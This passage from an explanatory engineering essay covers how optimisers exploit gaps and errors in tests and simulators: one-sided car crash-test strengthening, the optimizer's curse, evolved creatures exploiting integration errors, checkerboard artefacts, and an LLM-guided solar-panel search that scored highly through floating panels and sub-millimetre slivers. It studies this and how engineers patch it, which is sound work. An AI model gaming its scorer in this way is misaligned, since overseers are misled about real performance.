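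Tests on real panels also show the two kinds of buckling combining. Butler, Lillico and colleagues (2001), in *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, compressed five aluminium panels until they collapsed. An optimisation program based on ideal buckling theory had designed the panels. In every panel, different forms of buckling interacted in the final failure, and the researchers highlighted one form that was violent and unpredictable.

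Flaws can also change which design is best. Rothwell (1974), in *An experimental investigation of the efficiency of a range of channel section struts*, describes an example by Thompson and Lewis in which the most efficient imperfect strut bows before its walls wrinkle. With larger flaws, the optimum may virtually disappear. Maquoi and Massonnet similarly found that, for box columns of equal weight, real strength barely changed near the point where the buckling loads are equal. An engineer who chose the naive optimum might therefore get a reasonable shape but badly overestimate its strength, so the greatest danger is in treating the optimiser's predicted load as the load the strut can safely carry.

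### Cars strengthened on one side

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation funded by car insurers, introduced the small overlap crash test. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with only the driver's-side quarter of its width. The impact largely bypasses the car's main front structure. Only about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating at first, so carmakers began strengthening them.

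IIHS later took seven small SUVs that all had good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. The results in IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) ranged from good to poor:

| Vehicle | Passenger-side rating | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar structural performance on both sides |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Same structural performance, but the driver dummy's head slid between the airbags |
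| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more crushing of the cabin |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more crushing |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more crushing |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more crushing; the door-hinge pillar tore off |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more crushing; the door opened |

With the bumper covers off, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides, so engineers could not have found the other differences by looking. IIHS thinks the makers of the Forester and the CX-5 probably used stronger material or a few extra millimetres of thickness on the driver's side. Some differences may have had other causes. The steering wheel and pedals need supports that may also brace the driver's side, and the gaps for the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be normal variation between tests.

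IIHS also ran an older test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, with 40% of the vehicle's width overlapping the barrier, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Carmakers sell many models worldwide, and countries where people drive on the left run this test on the opposite side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so carmakers had less reason to make both sides equally strong. Two vehicles are little evidence, but the results fit the idea that carmakers protected the sides that were tested.

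In this case, carmakers' engineers decided what to strengthen, using simulation as one of their tools, and they knew which side IIHS would hit in its test. IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if this let them improve more vehicles quickly, because every car has a driver but not always a passenger. Much of the difference between the two sides may therefore reflect a sensible order of work rather than an attempt to game the rating. But a buyer could not tell from a good rating that the front passenger might be much less safe than the driver.

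IIHS began rating the passenger's side in October 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its highest safety award. *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (IIHS, 2017) reports that, of the first 13 cars rated, ten were good, one was acceptable and two were marginal. None had a marginal or poor structure, and the main remaining problem was inconsistent airbag protection. These cars were newer than the seven SUVs and of a different type, so comparing the two groups does not show how much of the difference came from the prospect of a rating. A later round of tests on small SUVs is a closer comparison. Five of the seven earned good ratings, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*.

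*Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that by March 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS had tested had a good rating on both sides. In frontal crashes on real roads, drivers of vehicles with a good driver-side rating were 12% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles with a poor one. The changes on the passenger side probably save lives too, but IIHS did not calculate a figure for passengers, because the passenger seat is often empty.

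Fixing one weakness does not guarantee good results in other crashes. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* reports that all 20 small SUVs tested had good ratings in the original side-impact test, but their performance varied widely in a more demanding version.

### How engineers found the gaps

The gaps lasted for very different lengths of time, and adding the missing condition worked better in some cases than in others.

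| Case | How engineers found the gap | How long it took | Did adding the condition close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoils | Calculated drag at other speeds | Found within the same study | Mostly, but small bumps and some impractical shapes remained |
| Struts and panels | Analysed flaws and tested panels to collapse | Decades of work, with a design rule still falling short in 2017 | Only for the flaws included |
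| Cars | Crashed them on the other side | Four years | Almost entirely, for this type of crash |

Checking was harder for IIHS than for Drela, which explains some of the difference. Drela needed only a few more runs of a simulator he was already using, whereas IIHS had to destroy a vehicle for each test.

Testing is also harder when there are more possible conditions to cover. A car has two front corners, so one extra test covered the missing side. Speed varies continuously, but Drela could sample it closely enough to get a useful airfoil. Manufacturing flaws are harder to cover because they can take countless shapes and depend on the material, thickness and manufacturing method. An engineer must choose which flaws to simulate, and Shen and Wadee report that researchers have not agreed on how to determine the flaws' shape and size.

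## How do optimisers exploit errors in the simulator?

A simulator exploit is a design that scores well only because the simulator's prediction for it is wrong, as when a contest controller drew heat that was missing from the gas bill. Drela's first optimised airfoil was not an exploit, because it really did have low drag at the lift coefficient he scored. Every simulator has errors, and most cause little trouble in ordinary use. They cause more trouble in optimisation because the optimiser returns the design with the best prediction, and a design can get the best prediction by being good or by benefiting from an error.

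### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose an engineer compares several façades for an office, which would actually use 100 kWh per square metre a year with any of them. The simulator is right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 5 kWh. The engineer picks the façade with the lowest prediction, which tends to be below 100 kWh and to fall further as the number of candidates grows.

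| Candidates | Average error of the best prediction, in standard deviations | Predicted energy use | Real energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 95.8 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 92.3 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 87.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 83.8 | 100 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and calculated it for up to ten options. The last two rows extend that calculation.

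The curse doesn't require equally good candidates or normally distributed errors. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof for the case where higher values are better. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's. If estimates are right on average, the truly best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

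Real differences between the candidates weaken the optimiser's curse. When three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the chosen one looks on average 0.54 standard deviations better than it is, compared with 0.85 when all three are equal. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.) At three standard deviations apart, the figure is 0.07. An engineer can therefore be fairly confident in a large improvement, but the curse is close to full strength late in a search, when the remaining candidates are almost equally good.

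The errors to worry about are those that vary from one design to another, because errors that affect all candidates equally don't change their ranking. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the decision maker will then pick an overestimated option. If the errors are always identical, that chance falls to 50%, and the chosen option's estimate is right on average.

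Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what the engineer expected beforehand. If façades of this kind average 100 kWh, and real differences between them are about as large as the simulator's errors, a prediction of 80 kWh becomes 90. When all the estimates are equally reliable, this adjustment makes the leading design look less good but doesn't change which design comes first. When some are less reliable, it moves those further towards the average, so a design with a slightly worse but more reliable estimate can come out ahead. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities this method needs.

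Real searches can do worse than the table suggests, because an optimiser doesn't draw its candidates at random. Once it finds a design that benefits from an error, it tries similar designs, some of which may benefit even more.

### Creatures that swam on rounding errors

Some of the best-known early examples come from artificial life, where researchers evolve simulated creatures. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman and colleagues, collects many of them. In one, Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that could swim. His simulator initially used Euler's method, which moves each body part in a straight line at its current speed for one short time step, then updates the speed.

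This method worked well for typical motion, but it adds energy when parts move back and forth quickly. For a part that vibrates like a weight on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², where h is the length of the step and ω is the frequency in radians per second. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a part vibrating at 1 radian per second gains 0.01% per step, too little to notice. At 50 radians per second, it gains 25% per step. Tests with ordinary swimming movements would not reveal the error, but evolution favoured creatures whose movements exploited it.

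In another experiment, the simulator took longer time steps for smaller bodies. Creatures evolved to have only a few cells, so the simulator took long time steps and modelled them less accurately.

### Checkerboards

Topology optimisation decides where in a region to put material. The software divides a plate, for example, into thousands of small squares called finite elements and chooses which to fill, usually to make the stiffest structure it can from a limited amount of material. Early results often included patches in which filled and empty squares alternated like a checkerboard. *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, by Sigmund and Petersson, surveys the causes of this pattern and the ways to avoid it.

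The solid squares in a checkerboard patch touch only at their corners. Real joints like this would have no width, so the patch would come apart or fold under almost any load, but in the simulation it is very stiff.

The error comes from the way simple elements represent deformation. Each square has a node at each corner, and the simulator calculates how the whole square deforms from the movement of those four points. When a load stretches a checkerboard, the two solid squares that meet at a node pull on it with equal and opposite forces, so the simulator predicts that the patch stretches as evenly as a solid plate. It gives the patch half the stiffness of a solid plate in every direction, which is the most that half the material could provide. Solid strips containing the same amount of material would be half as stiff as the plate along their length but have almost no stiffness at right angles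 to it.

A finer mesh does not help, because the same forces balance in squares of any size.

Checkerboards are even more attractive because of how engineers treat partly filled squares. The software allows these squares during the search but gives them a low stiffness, so that the final design is mostly solid and empty squares. A common rule is to cube the density, which makes a patch of half-filled squares one-eighth as stiff as a solid plate. A checkerboard with the same amount of material appears to be half as stiff as the plate.

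Filtering removes this advantage. Before each simulation, the software replaces every square's density with an average over its neighbourhood. With a plain average over three-by-three blocks, a solid square in a checkerboard gets a density of 5/9, because its block contains five solid squares and four empty ones, and an empty square gets 4/9. Cubing these densities makes the patch only about 13% as stiff as a solid plate, so using it no longer improves the score. A solid bar several squares wide is much less affected, because only its edges blur.

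The filter also rules out bars thinner than the averaging neighbourhood, even where a thin bar would be useful. Engineers can instead use elements with extra nodes along their edges, which represent a corner joint more accurately. These elements take longer to compute, and they do not guarantee a stable result if the density can vary within an element.

### Floating solar panels

A horizontal solar panel makes poor use of the morning and evening sun. At 7:00 on the summer solstice in Boston, when the sun is about 20° above the horizon, it catches only a third of the light it would catch if it faced the sun. In 2012, Bernardi and colleagues showed that a three-dimensional structure could generate more energy from the same area of roof. One of their designs was an open cube, with panels on its floor and four walls.

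*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), a paper from Google, uses a language model to search for better designs. The model writes a program that lists the corners of triangular panels. A simulator then traces sunlight onto the panels every six minutes from sunrise to sunset, checks which parts are in shadow, and follows each reflected ray to the next panel it hits. The score is the energy collected over the day, and the language model revises the program to raise it. Before the search, a coding agent reproduced the 2012 calculations, and the researchers corrected several small errors in the original simulator.

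The first search produced designs that generated about four times as much energy as a flat panel. But some of their panels floated in mid-air, where low sunlight could pass beneath them and reach other panels.

The simulator modelled light but not gravity, so it may have calculated the energy of these designs correctly. The problem did not require anything to hold the panels up. The coding agent proposed a check that starts from the panels touching the ground and moves from panel to panel through shared corners. If it cannot reach every panel, the design gets a heavy penalty.

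This check is only a rough substitute for structural engineering. It rejects a panel on a thin pole, which would be buildable and cast little shadow. It accepts two panels that touch at a single corner, although that joint would be as weak as those in a checkerboard.

The next search also produced very high scores, this time by exploiting a real error in the simulator. The new designs contained slivers less than a millimetre wide and panels stacked with tiny gaps between them. The simulator failed to detect panels across such small gaps, so light passed through solid panels and several could collect the same sunlight. The simulator probably missed them because ray tracers often ignore obstacles very close to a ray's starting point, so that a panel does not shade itself. The search also found designs that avoided shadows by placing panels outside the permitted volume.

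Brenner and colleagues added penalties for overlapping panels and enforced the boundaries of the permitted volume. They then ran new searches with different limits on total panel area:

| Design | Panel area (flat panel = 1) | Energy compared with flat panel | Energy compared with open cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Open cube (2012) | 5 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| Table with two walls and a roof | up to 3 | 1.99 | 0.89 |
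| Cavity open to the south | up to 5 | 2.30 | 1.03 |
| Tilted waffle | up to 20 | 2.29 | 1.02 |

How impressive these results look depends heavily on the baseline. The cavity generates 130% more energy than a flat panel but only 2.9% more than the cube, a human design from 2012 with the same panel area. Before the patches, the best designs appeared to beat the cube by nearly 80%, although the early search may have had a different limit on area. The table may be the most useful result, because it generates 89% of the cube's energy with 40% less panel.

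The waffle generated slightly less energy than the cavity despite a much higher area limit. That limit also allowed the cavity, so the search failed to find a better design that was within its limits. Brenner and colleagues see the result as a sign that densely packed panels shade each other too much, which may be true of waffles.

All of these figures are for direct sunlight on a single June day. The waffle's partitions tilt 19° to the south because the noon sun was 19° from vertical that day, whereas in late December it would be about 66° from vertical. Like Drela's first airfoil, the waffle suits the one condition it was scored on, and the patches did not change that.

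### Surrogates and the edge of the data

Accurate simulations are often too slow to run the thousands of times a search needs, so engineers often use a surrogate model instead. A surrogate is usually accurate near the designs it was fitted to and less reliable further away.

An optimiser tends to leave the area where the surrogate is accurate. Close to the data, the surrogate's errors are small, so only a very good design gets a very good prediction. Further away, the errors are larger in both directions, and the optimiser moves towards designs that the surrogate overestimates and passes over those it underestimates.

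A surrogate may have this problem even if it tests well. Engineers usually test it on designs held back from its training data, but the optimiser searches for unusual ones. *HFORD* (2026), on the design of tiny inductors for microchips, uses the term "optimization illusion" for a design that gets a near-perfect surrogate score but fails in the full simulation, even though the surrogate did well on its test data.

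*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a set of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, includes an extreme example. One task is to maximise an airfoil's lift-to-drag ratio as predicted by NeuralFoil, the surrogate that Sharpe and Hansman applied to the Daedalus problem. NeuralFoil also outputs a confidence score for each prediction. Without constraints, the search ended at meaningless shapes with predicted ratios of 400 to 700 and confidence close to zero. Making the airfoil thinner and more curved raised the predicted ratio but lowered the confidence.

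With a minimum confidence of 90% and several limits on shape, four search methods all reached a ratio of about 360. XFOIL, a slower and more accurate program, calculated about 327 for the same designs, 9% lower. The error was much smaller when minimising drag at Drela's six lift coefficients, where the two programs' results for the four best designs differed by at most 0.5%.

Fazliani and colleagues also searched for the car shape with the least drag. Four search methods again agreed on the answer, a drag coefficient of about 0.065, far below that of any ordinary car. Their agreement doesn't show that the answer is right, because they all searched the same surrogate. The rear of the car almost touched the ground, and 13 of the 20 shape parameters were at their bounds. When the researchers tightened the bounds, even more parameters reached them. The researchers had no simulator to check the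 result.

Yeh (2026) did check, in *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*. He optimised the layers of copper and ceramic in a power module, a component that switches large currents in electric vehicles. Each simulation took almost three hours, so he ran only 60, fitted surrogates to 48 of them and kept the other 12 for testing. He then searched for designs with little warping, low stress in the ceramic and little strain in the solder.

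Fresh simulations of the best designs confirmed the predicted warping to within about 1%. But for the designs with the lowest predicted ceramic stress, the surrogate's predictions were 26% too low. Most of the designs the searches returned had at least one layer at or very near its thickness limit, where Yeh had few simulations. In this case, there was a warning in the test data. The warping surrogate explained 99% of the variation among the 12 test designs, but the ceramic stress surrogate explained only about 31%.

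### Keeping a surrogate search honest

Engineers limit these errors mainly by keeping the search close to the data, making uncertain predictions count for less, or running new simulations where the search ends up.

A trust region keeps the search close to designs that engineers have already simulated. Wang, Tan Jerome and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sensor Placement for Hydrogen Leak Detection in Enclosed Infrastructure*, used one to place 15 hydrogen sensors in a simulated car park. They scored each layout out of 1, based on how many of 180 simulated leaks the sensors detected, how quickly, and how well they covered the floor. When the researchers searched a surrogate without this limit, it overestimated the score by 0.11. That error was more than twice the improvement from a plain grid of sensors (0.782) to the best layout found without a surrogate (0.826).

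Wang and colleagues then penalised layouts in which sensors moved more than 5 metres from a layout already scored on the simulated leaks. The gap fell to 0.017 and changed direction, so the surrogate no longer overestimated the scores. But the search now stayed in the areas that earlier searches had favoured, and it left a blind spot in the middle of the car park. To reduce the blind spot, they started some searches from random layouts and added a bonus for floor coverage. The final layout scored 0.817, slightly below the 0.826 from the slower search.

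Researchers have tried several ways of deciding how far a design can be from the data before it should be rejected. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) measures each wing's distance from its 20 nearest neighbours in the data and rejects wings beyond a fixed limit. Changing an aircraft's shape and controls together also changes the conditions it flies through. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) therefore requires the surrogate to be reliable only in the conditions each design meets during its manoeuvres. Requiring reliability everywhere would reject good designs because of conditions they never encounter.

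The second method is to add an uncertainty term to the score. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization*, trained a surrogate that predicts an airfoil's average drag at six speeds and also gives a range for each prediction. Instead of minimising the predicted drag, they minimised the top of that range:

score = predicted drag + w × predicted uncertainty

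The engineer chooses the weight w according to how cautious they want to be. An airfoil with a slightly worse prediction can now rank first if its prediction is less uncertain. The table shows how much each search reduced drag from three starting airfoils, in drag counts averaged over five runs. One drag count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001.

| Starting airfoil | Plain search: predicted / simulated | With uncertainty term: predicted / simulated | Search using only full simulations |
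|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 22.6 / 12.7 | 33.2 / 26.9 | 33.5 |
| A2 | 19.8 / 16.0 | 20.9 / 22.7 | 23.4 |
| A3 | 92.9 / 65.4 | 91.6 / 87.5 | 91.5 |

On test data, the surrogates' average error was about one count, but in case A3 the plain search ended at airfoils where the error was 27.5 counts. The uncertainty term reduced this error to about 7 counts and led to better airfoils, because the search wasted less effort on false improvements. The plain search's results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 counts in the simulated reduction for A3.

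However, the uncertainty estimate is itself a prediction, and it can be wrong for designs unlike the training data. An optimiser may then find a design whose predicted score is too high but whose estimated uncertainty is very low. The glider study therefore uses both an uncertainty estimate and its distance limit.

The third method, running new simulations, corrects the surrogate in the region the search has reached. Yeh added his 13 newly simulated designs to the data, refitted the surrogates and searched again. For the design with the best balance between the three goals, the error in predicted ceramic stress fell from 16.5% to 1.2%. For the design with the lowest predicted stress, it fell from 26.3% to 10.3%, and another round, with eight more designs, reduced it only to 9.8%.

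New data can also make a surrogate more accurate on a type of design missing from its original training data. In *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026), a surrogate trained on some families of cars had an average error of 14.9% on an unfamiliar sedan. Guessing the average drag every time would have been far more accurate. Training the surrogate on new simulations of similar sedans reduced the error to 1.8%.

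New simulations can't make a surrogate more accurate than the simulator. When Yeh repeated four simulations on a finer mesh, the ceramic stress changed by up to 16% in either direction, so he cannot tell how much of the remaining 10% error comes from the surrogate. None of the designs he confirmed had less ceramic stress than the best of the 60 he started with, although the searches had led him to expect lower stress.

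### Does the patching ever end?

When engineers fix one error, the optimiser moves to the best remaining design, which may depend on another error. This happened in Google's search when the slivers replaced the floating panels. In the Smart Buildings Challenge, correcting the gas bill would leave the error in the temperature of the returning air.

But engineers do not have to patch every error. An exploit wins only if the error lets it outscore every legitimate design. If each patch removes the largest remaining error without adding a new one, legitimate designs eventually score highest. After Sims patched the exploits in his simulator, for example, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

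The checkerboard shows how much it helps to understand the cause of an error. Filtering removes the false stiffness of any fine alternation between solid and empty squares, so engineers did not have to ban one pattern after another. Other difficulties remained, and Sigmund and Petersson describe how changing the mesh can lead to a qualitatively different design, as can changing the settings on the same mesh. Neither difficulty is a new version of the checkerboard, so filtering did fix that error.

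Patching is less likely to end with surrogates, because their errors come from missing data and not from a mistake that someone can correct once. Each round of simulations fills one gap, and the search can move on to the next. In practice, the remaining error needs to be smaller than the improvement the engineer hopes to find, which it was not in Yeh's case.

The solar structures are harder to judge. Brenner and colleagues report no further exploits after their patches, but they rely on a coding agent and a human expert to recognise one. Floating panels and tiny slivers are easier to recognise than an error that favours one ordinary-looking design by 2% or 3%. The final gain over the cube was 2.9%, and it came from a search through 200 candidates. If all 200 had really been as good as the cube, and the simulator's errors had varied by 1% between designs, the best would still have appeared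 to beat the cube by about 2.7%.

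## How are missing requirements written into the optimisation problem?

When engineers notice a missing requirement, they have to add it in a form the optimiser can use. They can do this in several ways, and the same requirement can lead to very different designs depending on which they choose.

In the cold office example, suppose that each extra degree of indoor temperature costs €100 in heating per season, the staff need 21 °C, and the optimiser may choose any temperature from 16 to 23 °C. If the score is heating cost alone, the optimiser chooses 16 °C, which saves €500 compared with 21 °C.

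### Limits and hard constraints

The simplest fix is to raise the lower limit on the thermostat setting from 16 to 21 °C. The optimiser then cannot propose a colder setting, however much it would save.

But such a limit covers only what the optimiser sets directly. The staff need a warm room, and setting the thermostat to 21 °C may still leave it at 18 °C if the optimiser has also chosen a boiler that is too small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a building controller can guarantee limits on its own actions by construction, but can only predict whether future sensor readings will stay within theirs.

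A hard constraint applies to the predicted outcome. In the first section's notation, g is 21 minus the lowest temperature in working hours, and the optimiser may return only designs where g is zero or less. In the example, it returns 21 °C.

Sometimes no design can meet the constraint, so the optimiser has nothing to return. This would happen if no boiler on the list could heat the building enough on one very cold Monday. Liebeskind and colleagues had the same problem with controllers in their simulated Brussels house. A test period could start with the house already outside its comfort range, and the heat pump could not cool it, so no controller could have met the limits at every step. Engineers therefore need a fallback. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), which tests controllers for the Smart Buildings Challenge, Chen, Mohorčič and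 colleagues first make the violation as small as possible and then reduce the cost.

A pass-or-fail result also gives the search no direction, because 20.9 °C and 16 °C both fail. Most methods therefore also use the size of the violation.

### Penalties

A penalty lets the optimiser violate the requirement at a price. The result depends on the shape of the penalty as well as its size:

| Penalty for a room below 21 °C | Temperature chosen |
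|---|---|
| €50 per squared degree | 20 °C |
| €500 per squared degree | 20.9 °C |
| €80 per degree | 16 °C |
| €120 per degree | 21 °C |

A quadratic penalty adds very little to the score for a small shortfall. At €50 per squared degree, a room 0.1 degrees too cold adds €0.50 to the score and saves €10 of heating. The optimiser keeps lowering the temperature until the next small step adds as much penalty as it saves in heating. For a shortfall of s degrees, the penalty is 50s², which grows at 100s euros per degree. Heating savings are €100 per degree, so the two balance at s = 1. With a penalty of €500 per squared degree, they balance at s = 0.1.

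Raising the weight shrinks the shortfall but never removes it. The engineer would need a weight of €50,000 to get within 0.001 degrees of the requirement. The score would then change so steeply near 21 °C that many search methods would slow down or become inaccurate because of rounding errors.

Here, a linear penalty either keeps the temperature at 21 °C or lets it fall all the way to 16 °C. At €80 per degree, each degree below 21 °C saves €100 and adds an €80 penalty, so the optimiser gains €20 per degree and goes down to 16 °C. At €120, it would lose €20 per degree, so it stays at 21 °C. The penalty's sharp corner at 21 °C makes it effective but also causes trouble for methods that rely on a smooth slope.

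### The shadow price

The switch from 16 to 21 °C happens at a weight of €100, which is the constraint's shadow price. A shadow price, also called a Lagrange multiplier, is the rate at which the best achievable score would improve if the engineer relaxed a constraint slightly. A constraint that the best design meets with room to spare has a shadow price of zero, because relaxing it would not improve the score.

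To derive the general rule, let V(s) be the lowest possible heating cost when the room may be s degrees too cold. V(0) is then the cost of meeting the requirement in full. Let λ be the shadow price, which is the rate at which V falls as s rises from zero. If each further degree of cold saves no more than the one before, the total saving cannot exceed λs, so V(s) ≥ V(0) − λs. Adding a linear penalty with weight w gives

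V(s) + ws ≥ V(0) + (w − λ)s

If w is larger than λ, the right-hand side is above V(0) for every shortfall, so the best choice is no shortfall. If w is smaller than λ, a small shortfall lowers the original objective by more than the penalty adds, so the optimiser will return a design that falls short. A linear penalty therefore enforces a requirement when its weight exceeds the shadow price.

A quadratic penalty ws² on a shortfall s grows at a rate of 2ws, which is zero when s is zero, so the optimiser can always improve its score by accepting some shortfall as long as the shadow price λ is positive. If λ stays constant, the shortfall is λ/(2w), which gives the 1 degree and 0.1 degrees in the table.

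A penalty weight above the shadow price at 21 °C can still be too low if a larger shortfall brings an extra saving. Suppose that an office kept at 16 °C needs no boiler, which saves another €200. Going from 21 to 16 °C now saves €700, or €140 per degree on average, while a penalty of €120 per degree adds only €600, so the optimiser chooses 16 °C. In such cases the weight has to exceed the largest average saving per degree that any shortfall offers.

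Engineers rarely know the shadow price before they solve the problem, and it differs from one building to the next. To measure how much this matters, Chen and colleagues tested versions of one predictive controller with either a hard comfort constraint or one of several linear penalties, and left everything else the same. They ran each version in the contest's 30 practice scenarios and in 48 new buildings. The table gives comfort loss first, then the combined loss from energy cost and carbon, in thousandths per step. The two add up to the score, apart from rounding.

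| Treatment of comfort | Practice scenarios | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 0.16 + 8.34 | 0.59 + 10.47 |
| Penalty weight 100,000 | 0.16 + 8.34 | 0.59 + 10.47 |
| Penalty weight 10,000 | 0.16 + 8.32 | 1.10 + 10.39 |
| Penalty weight 3,000 | 1.04 + 8.10 | 44.75 + 8.21 |
| Penalty weight 1,000 | 137.5 + 4.64 | 629.0 + 1.89 |

The largest penalty gave the same result as the hard constraint, as the rule predicts. A weight of 10,000 scored slightly better than either in the practice scenarios, so an engineer would have chosen it, but it scored 3.9% worse than the hard constraint in the new buildings. The gap was 11.6% in Phoenix and zero in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. A weight of 3,000 did much worse. In the practice scenarios it appeared to trade a modest amount of comfort for lower energy use, but in almost every new building it led the optimiser to abandon comfort. Only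 a weight far above every shadow price is safe in an unknown building, and at that point the engineer might as well use the hard constraint.

The same experiment helps show whether the contest's score values comfort enough. When Chen and colleagues lowered the controller's weight from 10,000 to 3,000 in the practice scenarios, the unweighted comfort loss rose by 1.47 thousandths and the weighted energy and carbon loss fell by 0.22 thousandths. Each extra unit of comfort loss therefore reduced the weighted energy and carbon loss by about 0.15 units. The contest gives comfort a weight of 0.6, about four times as much. These figures are averages over 30 scenarios, so allowing discomfort could still improve the score in one building on one very cold morning.

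If the contest had set the comfort weight below 0.15, it would have rewarded controllers that left rooms cold. At a weight of 0.006, the controller that largely ignored comfort would have scored 28% better than the one with the hard constraint.

### Barriers and adjustable prices

A barrier keeps the search away from a limit by making the score worse as a design approaches it from the safe side. For the office, the optimiser would minimise

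100T − μ ln(T − 21)

where T is the temperature and μ sets the strength of the barrier. The logarithm makes the score grow without limit as T falls towards 21 °C. The minimum is at T = 21 + μ/100, which is 21.5 °C when μ is 50 and 21.05 °C when μ is 5. The software usually starts with a strong barrier and weakens it in stages.

A barrier always leaves the room slightly too warm, which is the opposite error from a quadratic penalty. An engineer who stops the search early therefore still has a feasible design. But the search also has to start from a feasible design, and in a large problem finding one can be the hardest part. The formula is undefined below 21 °C, so it cannot be used to compare two designs that are both too cold.

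An augmented Lagrangian combines a moderate quadratic penalty with a linear price that the algorithm adjusts between searches. With a quadratic weight of €50 and a price of zero, the first search ends at 20 °C. The algorithm then raises the price by twice the quadratic weight times the 1 °C shortfall, which is €100. In the second search, that price cancels the saving from a colder room, and the quadratic term makes 21 °C the best choice. The €100 is the shadow price, which the algorithm has found without anyone supplying it. One correction was enough because heating cost is linear in temperature here, but real problems usually take several.

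The quadratic term is necessary because without it, adjusting the price would make the temperature jump back and forth between 16 °C and 23 °C. If the score contained only a price, charged for each degree below 21 °C and credited for each degree above, the optimiser would choose 16 °C at €99 per degree and 23 °C at €101.

If nothing can satisfy the constraint, the shortfall never disappears and the price keeps rising.

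### Ranking designs without a weight

Penalties are popular because they are simple, as Deb, in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, acknowledges, but someone has to choose the weight. His method avoids this by never adding cost and violation together. A genetic algorithm mostly needs to know which of two designs is better, and Deb decides that as follows:

- A feasible design beats an infeasible one.
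- Of two feasible designs, the one with the better score wins.
- Of two infeasible designs, the one with the smaller total violation wins, whatever their scores.

An office at 21.5 °C therefore ranks above one at 20.9 °C, even though it costs €60 more to heat, and an office at 20 °C ranks above one at 18 °C. The search raises the temperature towards 21 °C while designs are infeasible and lowers it towards 21 °C once they are feasible.

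Having several requirements can reintroduce a weight indirectly, because the software has to add violations measured in different units, such as a temperature 1 °C too low and a CO₂ concentration 200 ppm too high. Dividing each violation by its limit makes it possible to add them, but this scaling still determines which infeasible designs survive. The rules can also discard a promising design. If the minimum is 21 °C, an excellent layout that reaches 20.99 °C loses to a poor one that reaches 21 °C, even if a slightly larger radiator would have fixed the shortfall.

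### Leaving the choice to a person

These methods all require 21 °C. If the client isn't sure what temperature to require, the engineer can calculate the best design for each of several limits and show the client the results. Compared with requiring 21 °C in the office, requiring 20 °C would save €100 and requiring 19 °C would save €200.

Engineers often trace such a curve by varying the weight of a penalty, but this can miss most of the curve. In the office example, a linear penalty gives 16 °C at any weight below €100 and 21 °C at any weight above it. No weight makes 19 °C the single best answer, but engineers can get that answer directly by setting a limit of 19 °C.

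A trade-off curve also shows the point at which more comfort stops being worth the energy. Liebeskind and colleagues calculated how much more electricity their controllers used for each kelvin-hour of discomfort they avoided. Multiplied by the 192 square metres of the house, their figures are as follows:

| Part of the curve | Electricity per kelvin-hour avoided |
|---|---|
| Discomfort weights of about 0.05 to 0.4 | 0.08 to 0.6 kWh |
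| Weights of about 0.4 to 2 | up to 6.5 kWh |
| From a weight of 2 to a hard constraint, predictive controller | 13 kWh |
| The same step, two learning controllers | 25 and 75 kWh |

A family might happily use half a kilowatt-hour to avoid an hour in a room one degree too cold. Few would use 75.

But the person who chooses a point on the curve may not be the one who sits in the cold room. A landlord who pays for the heating and a tenant who doesn't would probably choose different points. A curve is also much harder to read with six requirements than with two.

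### Why the best design sits on the limit

None of the methods that enforce the requirement leaves the office at a comfortable 22 °C, unless an engineer stops a barrier search early. At any temperature above the 21 °C limit, a slightly lower one is cheaper and still feasible. More generally, if the optimiser would violate a constraint when allowed to, and the score improves all the way to the design that violates it, the best feasible design lies exactly on the limit.

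This makes the lowest acceptable temperature the target, so the staff get that temperature all winter, like the family whose house stays at the bottom of its comfort band.

A design on the limit also leaves no room for error. If the simulator's temperature errors are symmetrical, a room predicted to be at 21 °C will be colder than that half the time. The optimiser's curse probably raises that proportion, because the search favours designs whose temperature the simulator overestimates.

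Engineers respond by asking for more than they need. Suppose that the error in the predicted temperature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and ignore the curse:

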